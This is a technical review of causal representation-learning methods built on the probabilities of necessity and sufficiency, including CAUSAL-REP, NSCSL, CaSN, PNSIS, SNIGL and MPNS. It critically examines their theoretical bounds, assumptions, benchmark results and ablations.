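CAUSAL-REP was more accurate than the ordinary network on all seven pairs, but on four its lead was smaller than the variation reported for its score. Five of its accuracies were between 0.52 and 0.60. If half the test faces have the real attribute, guessing would score 0.5. In that case, on most pairs the algorithm avoided the spurious attribute but didn't learn much about the real one.

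The VAE did best on three pairs. Wang and Jordan attribute its success to correlations near 0.9 and to a failure of positivity, since only men in the sample had moustaches or goatees. That explanation fits two of the pairs, but in the third, moustaches and black hair, the correlation was only 0.76. CAUSAL-REP also used a VAE to estimate C in this experiment. So for these three pairs, the kind of information the algorithm set aside as C predicted the label better than what it kept, as expected if C had captured real features.

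For text, the researchers added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" at random to positive training reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each word a weight, relied heavily on the added words and did badly on reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy was about the same with and without them. Its most important phrases for Amazon included "love this camera" and "recommend this camera", which are plausible signs of a good rating. But for Yelp, one of its five dimensions consisted almost entirely of phrases such as "if you" and "you want", which seem unlikely to be sufficient causes of a rating.

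Star ratings also fit the causal model poorly because, like biopsy results, they are not caused by the input. A reviewer's opinion determines both the stars and the words, so every word has a PS and PN of 0. The experiment can therefore test whether CAUSAL-REP ignores the added words, but not whether it finds causes.

Three further datasets have ordinary test reviews and counterfactual ones, in which the patterns from training are less reliable.

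| Dataset | CAUSAL-REP, counterfactual reviews | Logistic regression, counterfactual reviews | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary reviews | Logistic regression, ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindle | 0.572 | 0.468 | 0.618 | 0.850 |
| IMDB-S | 0.621 | 0.570 | 0.682 | 0.836 |
| IMDB-L | 0.642 | 0.591 | 0.645 | 0.669 |

On the Kindle dataset, CAUSAL-REP gained 10.4 percentage points on counterfactual reviews and lost 23.2 on ordinary ones. Of the two methods, it is the better choice for Kindle reviews only if at least 69 per cent of future reviews resemble the counterfactual ones. For IMDB-L the threshold is 32 per cent, because CAUSAL-REP lost very little on ordinary reviews there.

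Wang and Jordan take the similar accuracy on both kinds of review as a sign that the representations are non-spurious. Similar accuracy is weak evidence unless the accuracy is also high, since random guessing would be equally accurate on both.

### What accuracy on shifted data can show

The 2022 draft called these experiments tests of out-of-distribution prediction. The journal version calls the altered data "non-spuriousness test sets", which is more modest but still an overstatement.

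A high score on reversed data is good evidence that a predictor does not depend mainly on the reversed feature, but it provides little evidence about other spurious features. Suppose every dog and no cat in the training and test photographs wears a red collar, and annotators ignore collars. A representation that recorded only collars would still predict every label correctly after researchers moved all the dogs from grass to sand. But its PS would be 0, because putting a red collar on a cat would not make annotators label it "dog".

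The tests provide even less evidence about PN, because a redundant feature usually doesn't reduce accuracy. A representation of a dog's face and four legs could score as well as one of the face alone. Wang and Jordan check efficiency against a known answer only in the simulation with Z₁ and Z₂.

Low accuracy may also mean either that the representation captured the wrong features or that it captured the right ones too weakly for the predictor to use. On the reversed CelebA photographs, a predictor that relied entirely on the spurious attribute would score about 0.1 if both attributes were evenly split. The ordinary network's 0.504 therefore doesn't show that it relied on earrings. It could have learned a mixture of both attributes, or very little about either.

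When people provide the labels, a researcher could estimate PS and PN more directly by editing photographs and asking for new labels. If the researcher added the feature to 200 photographs that lacked it and were labelled "no dog", and annotators changed 190 of the labels to "dog", PS would be about 0.95. Removing the feature from photographs labelled "dog" would give PN in the same way. Choosing the right edits is especially hard when the feature is an unnamed output of a neural network.

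### Later uses of the bound

*Unifying Invariance and Spuriousity for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) mentions the criticism that bounds on the probabilities of causation are too wide to assess the probabilities themselves. Wide bounds are less of a problem for training, where the aim is to raise the lower bound, than for a claim that a finished representation has a PNS of, say, 0.7. They are still a problem for training if the gap between the lower bound and PNS differs between features, as it did for features A and B.

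When a label can take more than two values, Wang and Jordan's bound counts any change away from the current label as a success, so changing the digit 3 to an 8 is as good as changing it to a 5. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* bounds a stricter quantity, the probability that one value of the cause would produce one label, a second value a second label, and so on, all in the same case. A representation meant to distinguish ten digits should arguably meet the stricter standard.

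Other methods estimate PNS for training without CAUSAL-REP's search for C. With one of these, CaRR, Yang and colleagues try to favour the label's causes over its effects. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) uses PNS to train models for new domains. In *Representation Learning*, Wang (2025) still defines non-spuriousness in causal terms.

### Necessary and sufficient causal graphs

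CAUSAL-REP starts from pixels or words, but in many sciences the variables already have meanings, and researchers want to know which of them affect an outcome and by what route. *On Learning Necessary and Sufficient Causal Graphs* (Cai, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) applies the probabilities of causation to this problem.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Algorithms that learn such graphs from data usually include every variable, although few may matter to the outcome being studied. For example, a person's genome differs from other people's at four to five million points, but a given trait may depend on only a few genes. Cai and colleagues call a graph sufficient if it keeps everything needed to describe how the outcome depends on its direct and indirect causes. They call it necessary and sufficient if no smaller graph is sufficient, so it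 contains only the paths that lead to the outcome.

They give each variable two scores. The conditional score is Wang and Jordan's conditional PNS, which holds the other variables fixed. The marginal score lets the other variables change in response. Suppose a gene affects a trait only through a protein. With the protein held fixed, changing the gene doesn't affect the trait, so the gene's conditional score is 0, but its marginal score can be high. The marginal score is therefore better suited to a graph that should include indirect causes.

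Estimating these probabilities is difficult with many variables, so the main algorithm, NSCSL, uses average effects instead. In a linear model, a variable's direct effect is the weight on its arrow to the outcome. Its total effect is the sum over all paths to the outcome, where each path contributes the product of its weights. If the gene's effect on the protein is 0.8 and the protein's effect on the trait is 0.5, the gene has a direct effect of 0 on the trait and a total effect of 0.4.

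Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference between direct and total effects with shoppers who buy nappies and beer. New fathers buy more of both, but neither purchase causes the other. Because being a new father and buying nappies are highly correlated, a regression cannot reliably estimate their separate effects on buying beer. Suppose it gives fatherhood a coefficient of 0.4 and nappies 0.6. Ranking by direct effect then wrongly puts nappies first. The estimated total effect of fatherhood is about 1, because the estimated graph also has a path from fatherhood through nappies to beer, while that of nappies is still 0.6. Ranking by total effect therefore correctly puts fatherhood first, although the true effect of nappies is 0.

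As printed, the paper's bound on the marginal score fails in the same example. The bound is the difference between the outcome's probability with and without the feature. For nappies and beer this difference would be well above 0, while the true marginal score is 0. The bound holds only if one makes the comparison separately among fathers and among other shoppers.

NSCSL learns the causal graph and selects variables at the same time. It fits a linear model on an acyclic graph, allows no arrows out of the outcome, and searches for a small set of variables whose combined effects are close to the maximum achievable with the full set. Cai and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the data grow, provided the noise is Gaussian with equal variance and the causal order is estimated correctly.

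In one simulation, only 2 of 19 candidate variables affected the outcome. With 1,000 samples, NSCSL found all the correct arrows and almost no false ones when it used total effects, and 67 per cent of the correct arrows when it used direct effects. NOTEARS, the graph-learning method that NSCSL builds on, also found every correct arrow, but 92 per cent of the arrows it reported counted as false.

That comparison favours NSCSL, because the rival methods are designed to recover the whole graph but Cai and colleagues scored them only against the part that leads to the outcome. An arrow between two irrelevant variables counted as false even if it existed in the true graph. In a simulation where every variable was relevant, NSCSL with total effects and NOTEARS had identical scores with 100 samples. The simulated arrows also all had positive weights, so a variable's effects along different paths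 could not cancel out, though they might in a real cell.

Cai and colleagues also tested NSCSL on measurements of proteins in single cells, with the protein Akt as the outcome. Of the eight methods compared, NSCSL came closest to the accepted graph of Akt's causes. A fairer comparison would first delete from the other seven methods' graphs every variable with no path to Akt, which takes almost no computing time.

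## Representations for new domains and several data types

CAUSAL-REP learns from a single collection of examples. Researchers often have several collections, or domains, that differ in style or origin, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same animals. They train a model on some domains and test it on another. They usually look for invariant features, whose relationship to the label is the same in every domain. In later work, the features should also be necessary and sufficient for the label.

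### Invariant features can still predict badly

*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* introduced a method called CaSN in 2023. Its motivating examples concern telling cats from foxes. A picture with a cat's legs in it must show a cat, but a cat's legs may be out of view. Cats always have pointed ears, but so do foxes. A short muzzle separates the two animals. With illustrative numbers, and assuming exogeneity and monotonicity, the scores are:

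| Feature | Cats among pictures with it | Cats among pictures without it | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's legs | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pointed ears | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short muzzle | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If these percentages hold in every domain, all three features are invariant. But a classifier that uses only legs would be right 95 per cent of the time in a domain where 90 per cent of pictures show a cat's legs, and 55 per cent of the time where 10 per cent do.

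The paper's opening example is less convincing. Every cat in the training data has visible feet, but some cats in the new domain do not. A picture without cat's feet therefore never shows a cat in training but sometimes does in the new domain, so the feature is not invariant.

### The PNS risk

CaSN computes two representations of each picture. The first, c, should capture what determines the label, and the second, c̄, should differ from c in a way that changes the label. The same classifier predicts the label from each. The PNS risk is the average of a + b, where a is the probability that the prediction from c is wrong and b is the probability that the prediction from c̄ is right.

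Under exogeneity and monotonicity, PNS is P(y | c) − P(y | c̄), and the risk is meant to estimate 1 minus this difference. But b measures the classifier's response to c̄, not the label an annotator would give. The classifier that labels a picture "camel" whenever it sees sand is wrong on 5 per cent of pictures, and if c̄ reverses the sand feature, the prediction from c̄ is right on the same 5 per cent. The risk is the sum of these two rates, 0.1, which implies a PNS of 0.9, although adding or removing sand never changes the true label.

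CaSN therefore depends on exogeneity, which fails for the sand. It has three versions, each meant to secure exogeneity under a different assumption about the data. The base version adds nothing to the objective, because the researchers prove that, under its best solution, the rest of the picture adds no information about the label once the representation is known. This is statistical sufficiency, which grass also has if it always appears with a dog's face. The second version penalises differences in the representations between domains. The third uses a penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every domain.

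The paper also rewrites the risk using M, the probability that the two predictions agree. With two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the two representations are drawn independently, then for each picture

M = (1 − a)b + a(1 − b) = a + b − 2ab

so the risk, a + b, equals M + 2ab. Here are two pictures:

| | a | b | Risk | M | 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
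| Second picture | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The paper states the formula for whole domains, multiplying the average of a by the average of b. Here that gives 0.38 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62, but the risk is 0.7. The product form fails because both kinds of error are concentrated in the same picture. The upper bound the paper derives from it, M + 2a, is 0.98 in this example and still holds, since b is never above 1.

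The researchers call M a measure of monotonicity, but it measures whether the classifier changes its prediction. Whether monotonicity holds depends on how the labels arise, and training a network can't make it hold.

### An adversary and a minimum distance

A feature with several values has a different PNS for each alternative. In another of the paper's examples, an animal with large eyes is certainly a cat, one with medium eyes is a cat half the time, and one with small eyes never is. The PNS of large eyes is 0.5 against medium eyes and 1 against small ones. (The paper's working gives some values of PN and PS above 1, because it applies formulas for yes-or-no causes to three eye sizes, but these two PNS values are right.)

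CaSN therefore trains for the worst case. The main network learns to lower the risk, while a second network, the adversary, learns to choose the alternative c̄ that raises it most. Without a constraint, the adversary could pick a c̄ almost identical to c, and no sensible classifier would change its prediction. CaSN avoids this by requiring c and c̄ to be more than a distance δ apart. This requirement is justified by assuming that inputs with different labels always have representations at least δ apart.

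This assumption does not imply the converse, that representations far apart have different labels. CaSN's classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, using fixed weights, and checks its sign. If the weights are 1 and 0, moving from (2, 0) to (2, 5) covers a distance of 5 but leaves the sum at 2, so the label stays the same. A perfect adversary could always find such a move, and the necessity part of the risk would then give the main network no information. The adversary may not find these moves, however, because its default learning rate is a tenth of the main network's.

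### A bound on the risk in a new domain

The paper also proves a bound on the risk in a domain the model has not seen. In simplified form,

risk in new domain ≤ β × (M + 2a) + η

where M and a are averages over the training domains. β is the largest factor by which any kind of example is more common in the new domain than in training. η covers examples that never occur in training, and equals their share of the new domain times the highest possible risk on them.

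Suppose M + 2a is 0.1, no kind of picture is more than three times as common in the new domain, and 20 per cent of the new pictures are unlike any in training. The risk on those pictures could be as high as 2, the maximum, so the bound is 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. For a model trained on photographs and tested on sketches, nearly every picture is new and η is close to 2, so the bound allows any result. The bound is informative only when the domains contain the same kinds of picture in different proportions.

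### CaSN's results in 2023

The researchers tested CaSN on PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. They held out each domain in turn. DANN, one of the comparison methods, trains a representation from which a second network cannot identify the domain.

| Method | PACS average | PACS worst domain | VLCS average | VLCS worst domain |
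|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 64.3 |
| DANN | 83.6 | 73.5 | 78.6 | 65.1 |
| CaSN, base | 86.0 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 64.8 |
| CaSN, IRM penalty | 83.5 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 65.7 |
| CaSN, penalty on domain differences | 85.5 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 65.9 |

CaSN's best worst-domain scores were higher than those of all eight competing methods, but no version of CaSN was best on everything. On PACS, the base version scored 0.5 points higher than ordinary training, a difference of only about one standard error, and on VLCS it scored slightly lower.

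Two other tests used datasets with a known spurious feature. In a coloured-digit dataset, colour agreed with the label in 90 per cent of images in one domain, 80 per cent in another and 10 per cent in a third. On the third, CaSN scored 10.3 per cent and ordinary training 10.0 per cent, while a classifier that used only colour would score 10 per cent. On photographs of birds and dogs with misleading backgrounds, CaSN raised average accuracy from 80.3 to 84.3 per cent, but accuracy on the worst group rose only from 8.3 to 9.7 per cent. CaSN still relied heavily on the spurious feature in both datasets.

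### A synthetic test with one real cause

To check what CaSN learns, the researchers generated data from a fair coin and named three features by their supposed causal roles. The label matches the result of the coin toss, except that noise reverses the label 15 per cent of the time.

| Name in the paper | How it arises | P(label 1) if present | P(label 1) if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient and necessary | The coin itself | 0.85 | 0.15 |
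| Sufficient, unnecessary | Always present on heads, 10% of the time on tails | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Necessary, insufficient | Present on 90% of heads, never on tails | 0.85 | 0.21 |

The label equation uses only the coin. The other two features are by-products of the coin, and setting either one by hand would leave the label unchanged, so their PN and PS are 0. Their names also seem to be swapped. The second feature resembles a necessary but insufficient feature because it accompanies every head and some tails, as pointed ears accompany every cat and some foxes. The third occurs only with heads but is sometimes missing, like a cat's visible legs.

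The paper uses Wang and Jordan's functional intervention to defend treating the by-products as causes. Under this intervention, setting a feature means redrawing the coin from the values compatible with that feature. But the data also contain a "spurious" variable, a mixture of the coin and random noise, and the same argument would make that variable a cause too.

The noise also breaks monotonicity, as in Wang and Jordan's XOR simulation. The coin's true PNS is 0.85, while the formula CaSN uses gives 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

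CaSN did recover the coin. The researchers compared the representation with each variable using distance correlation, which is 0 for unrelated variables and at most 1. With a weak spurious variable, the representation scored 0.90 with the coin, 0.65 and 0.67 with the by-products, and 0.13 with the spurious variable. With a stronger spurious variable, that variable's score rose to 0.37 and the coin's was 0.91. This is evidence that CaSN favours the best predictor of the label, but not that it can distinguish a cause from an equally good predictor.

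### Keeping features that belong to one domain

Some labels may have no feature that is both necessary and sufficient. *Unifying Invariance and Spuriousity for Graph Out-of-Distribution* therefore argues against discarding domain-specific features. Its method, PNSIS, classifies graphs such as molecules, whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. It uses one classifier for the invariant part of the graph and another for the rest. If the two parts are independent given the label, the predictions combine as

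logit P(y | both) = logit P(y | invariant part) + logit P(y | other part) − logit P(y)

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose half of all molecules are toxic, the invariant part gives a 70 per cent chance of toxicity and the other part gives 80 per cent. The odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 28 to 3, or 90 per cent. The second part need not cause toxicity to improve the prediction, just as a thermometer helps someone predict the temperature.

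The second classifier learns from labels predicted by the first, so PNSIS corrects for the first one's mistakes. If these labels are right 80 per cent of the time for each class, and the second classifier's output for a class is a probability of 0.68, the corrected probability is (0.68 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.8.

PNSIS finds the invariant part of a graph by minimising a PNS risk like CaSN's. One network learns to predict the label from the part it selects, and a second learns not to predict the label from its own part. In the published objective, the two networks have separate weights, and PNSIS uses only the first for prediction. The objective also includes a term that compares training environments, but this term depends only on the input graphs, so it can't change any weights. Unless the code connects the networks in some other way, the necessity term has no effect on the final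 invariant classifier.

On synthetic graphs with a misleading background structure, PNSIS scored between 76 and 81 per cent, while the best competing method at each level of bias scored between 59 and 62. The differences on real molecules were mostly much smaller. For predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV, PNSIS scored 0.7953 and the best competing method scored 0.7950, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In the paper's table, a competing method scored higher than PNSIS on two of three splits of a drug dataset, although the paper reports that PNSIS beat every competing method on every dataset.

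In a follow-up method called SNIGL, Chen and colleagues replaced the risk with a lower bound on PNS that does not need monotonicity:

[P(y | c) − P(y)] / [1 − P(c)] ≤ PNS

If half the students attend the revision course, this is (0.8 − 0.55)/0.5 = 0.5, the same lower bound as before. SNIGL also uses unlabelled graphs from the test domain to train its second classifier, which gives it an advantage over methods trained only on the other domains.

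SNIGL also beat all the methods it was compared with. However, six of its nine scores match those of PNSIS to four decimal places, including the reported variation, although the training objective had changed. The score of one competing method, GALA, rose from 58.0 to 72.0 per cent on the same synthetic test between the two papers, which cut the lead over it from 22 points to 8. It is therefore unclear from the two papers whether the new objective was an improvement.

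### Choosing blocks of a representation

In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (January 2026), Cheng and Li train a representation and then test it for necessity and sufficiency. They point out that invariance is a pattern in observed data and does not determine what an intervention would do. For example, an artefact of image processing might look the same in every domain and contribute nothing to the prediction.

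Intervening on "the first number" in a representation can be meaningless. Suppose two factors, u and v, describe a picture. One network could store them as (u, v) and another as (u + v, u − v), and both could make the same predictions. Changing only the first number would alter u alone in the first network but both factors in the second. Comparing effects across domains therefore requires each part of the representation to have the same meaning in every domain.

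Their method divides the representation into segments, which are blocks of numbers and not regions of the image. For each segment, it runs two tests on every training domain:

- Replace the segment with one from another image and keep the rest. The segment is necessary if few predictions remain correct.
- Keep the segment and replace the rest. The segment is sufficient if few predictions become wrong.

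The method ranks segments by their worst result across the training domains, keeps the top few and trains a new classifier on them. The ranking formula also has an optional stability term that rewards segments whose replacement leaves the prediction unchanged. This works against the necessity test, which rewards segments whose replacement changes the prediction. Two segments that both record a digit's shape would also each look unnecessary, since either can stand in for the other.

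Cheng and Li trained on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast digits, and tested on four other versions.

| Method | Average on new versions | Inverted digits | Thinned digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.9% | 9.8% | 38.4% |
| CaSN, IRM penalty | 73.0% | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Best three segments | 87.4% | 85.4% | 75.8% |

The method averaged 91.4 per cent on PACS when trained on two domains and tested on the other two, compared with 85.7 for CaSN and 83.5 for ordinary training. These gains are large, though the paper gives no error bars. A rival did better on one split, by 92.6 to 91.4 per cent, although Cheng and Li describe their method as the best on every split. A theorem predicts that causal segments will rank highest, but it assumes that causal and spurious information are already in separate segments, and separating them is the hardest part of the problem.

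### Several kinds of medical scan

*Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) applies PNS to models that learn new classes over time. *Seeking Necessary and Sufficient Information from Multimodal Medical Data* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to combine several kinds of data about one patient. Hospitals often lack some of the scans a model expects, so the method aims for each kind of data to carry enough information by itself.

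Their method, MPNS, starts from a model that splits each scan's representation into a part shared by all kinds of scan and a part specific to one kind. The researchers argue that the shared part is exogenous. To make the specific part approximately exogenous, they train the network so that this part doesn't reveal which kind of scan it came from. A second network, needed only in training, learns to produce features that lead to wrong answers, and these features supply the alternative values for PNS.

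MPNS enforces monotonicity by multiplying two error rates and making the product small. In the synthetic data with a coin, that product would be only 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, even though the coin reverses its usual effect in 15 per cent of cases. Sufficiency and necessity can also conflict. If each of four scans is sufficient alone, none is necessary when all four are available, as with the OR classifier. MPNS avoids a contradiction by scoring each scan separately, but its scores do not measure how much a doctor with all four scans would lose without one.

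The main test was to outline brain tumours in 100 patients from four kinds of MRI scan. The researchers added MPNS to two existing models and tested them on all 15 combinations of available scans. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the predicted outline overlaps the correct one.

| Model | Average without MPNS | Average with MPNS |
|---|---|---|
| ShaSpec | 74.21 | 74.30 |
| DC-Seg | 76.15 | 76.55 |

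On the most difficult region, DC-Seg gained at most 2.6 points, with one scan missing. With all four scans, its score on that region fell from 76.8 to 76.4. The average gains are too small to establish an improvement without error bars.

### How much of the gain comes from PNS

Each method adds several components at once, including extra networks and regularisation (penalties that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely). Regularisation can improve results on new domains whatever its causal interpretation. Ablations, which remove one component and retrain the model, can help separate these effects.

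| Method | Removed | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSN | M and the minimum distance, together | Synthetic | Less reliable at separating the coin from a by-product |
| PNSIS | PNS objective, or second classifier | Four molecule datasets | Lower scores in both cases |
| SNIGL | PNS objective, or second classifier | Four molecule datasets | Lower scores in both cases |
| MPNS | PNS terms for the shared part, the specific part or both | Synthetic | Lower correlation with the coin |

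Without M and the minimum distance, CaSN is close to an information bottleneck, since it minimises prediction error plus a penalty on the information kept. The researchers did not run this version on PACS or VLCS, so the half-point gain on PACS could come from the bottleneck alone.

The MPNS ablation reuses CaSN's synthetic data and has the same problems. With the strongest spurious variable, adding the PNS terms raised one data type's correlation with the coin from 0.50 to 0.65, but also its correlation with the spurious variable from 0.37 to 0.45. The terms may simply have made the representation more informative.

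SNIGL's ablation is the best evidence for PNS, because it used real molecules and kept the invariance objective and the second classifier. SNIGL's bound is a fraction whose numerator rewards accurate prediction, as ordinary training does. The denominator adds necessity by making the bound higher for parts of the graph that are common. If a part raises the chance of the label by 0.4, the bound is 0.5 when the part occurs in 20 per cent of graphs and 1 when it occurs in 60 per cent. An ablation that replaced the bound with its numerator would show whether necessity helped or the model simply benefited from more weight on accuracy.

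Cheng and Li report no ablation, although one would be easy with their method. They could train the final classifier once on three segments chosen at random and once on the three that scored best for sufficiency alone. If random segments also raised accuracy on inverted digits from 10 to 85 per cent, the gain would come from the representation or from using fewer numbers. If the segments chosen for sufficiency did as well as those chosen by both tests, the necessity test would add nothing.
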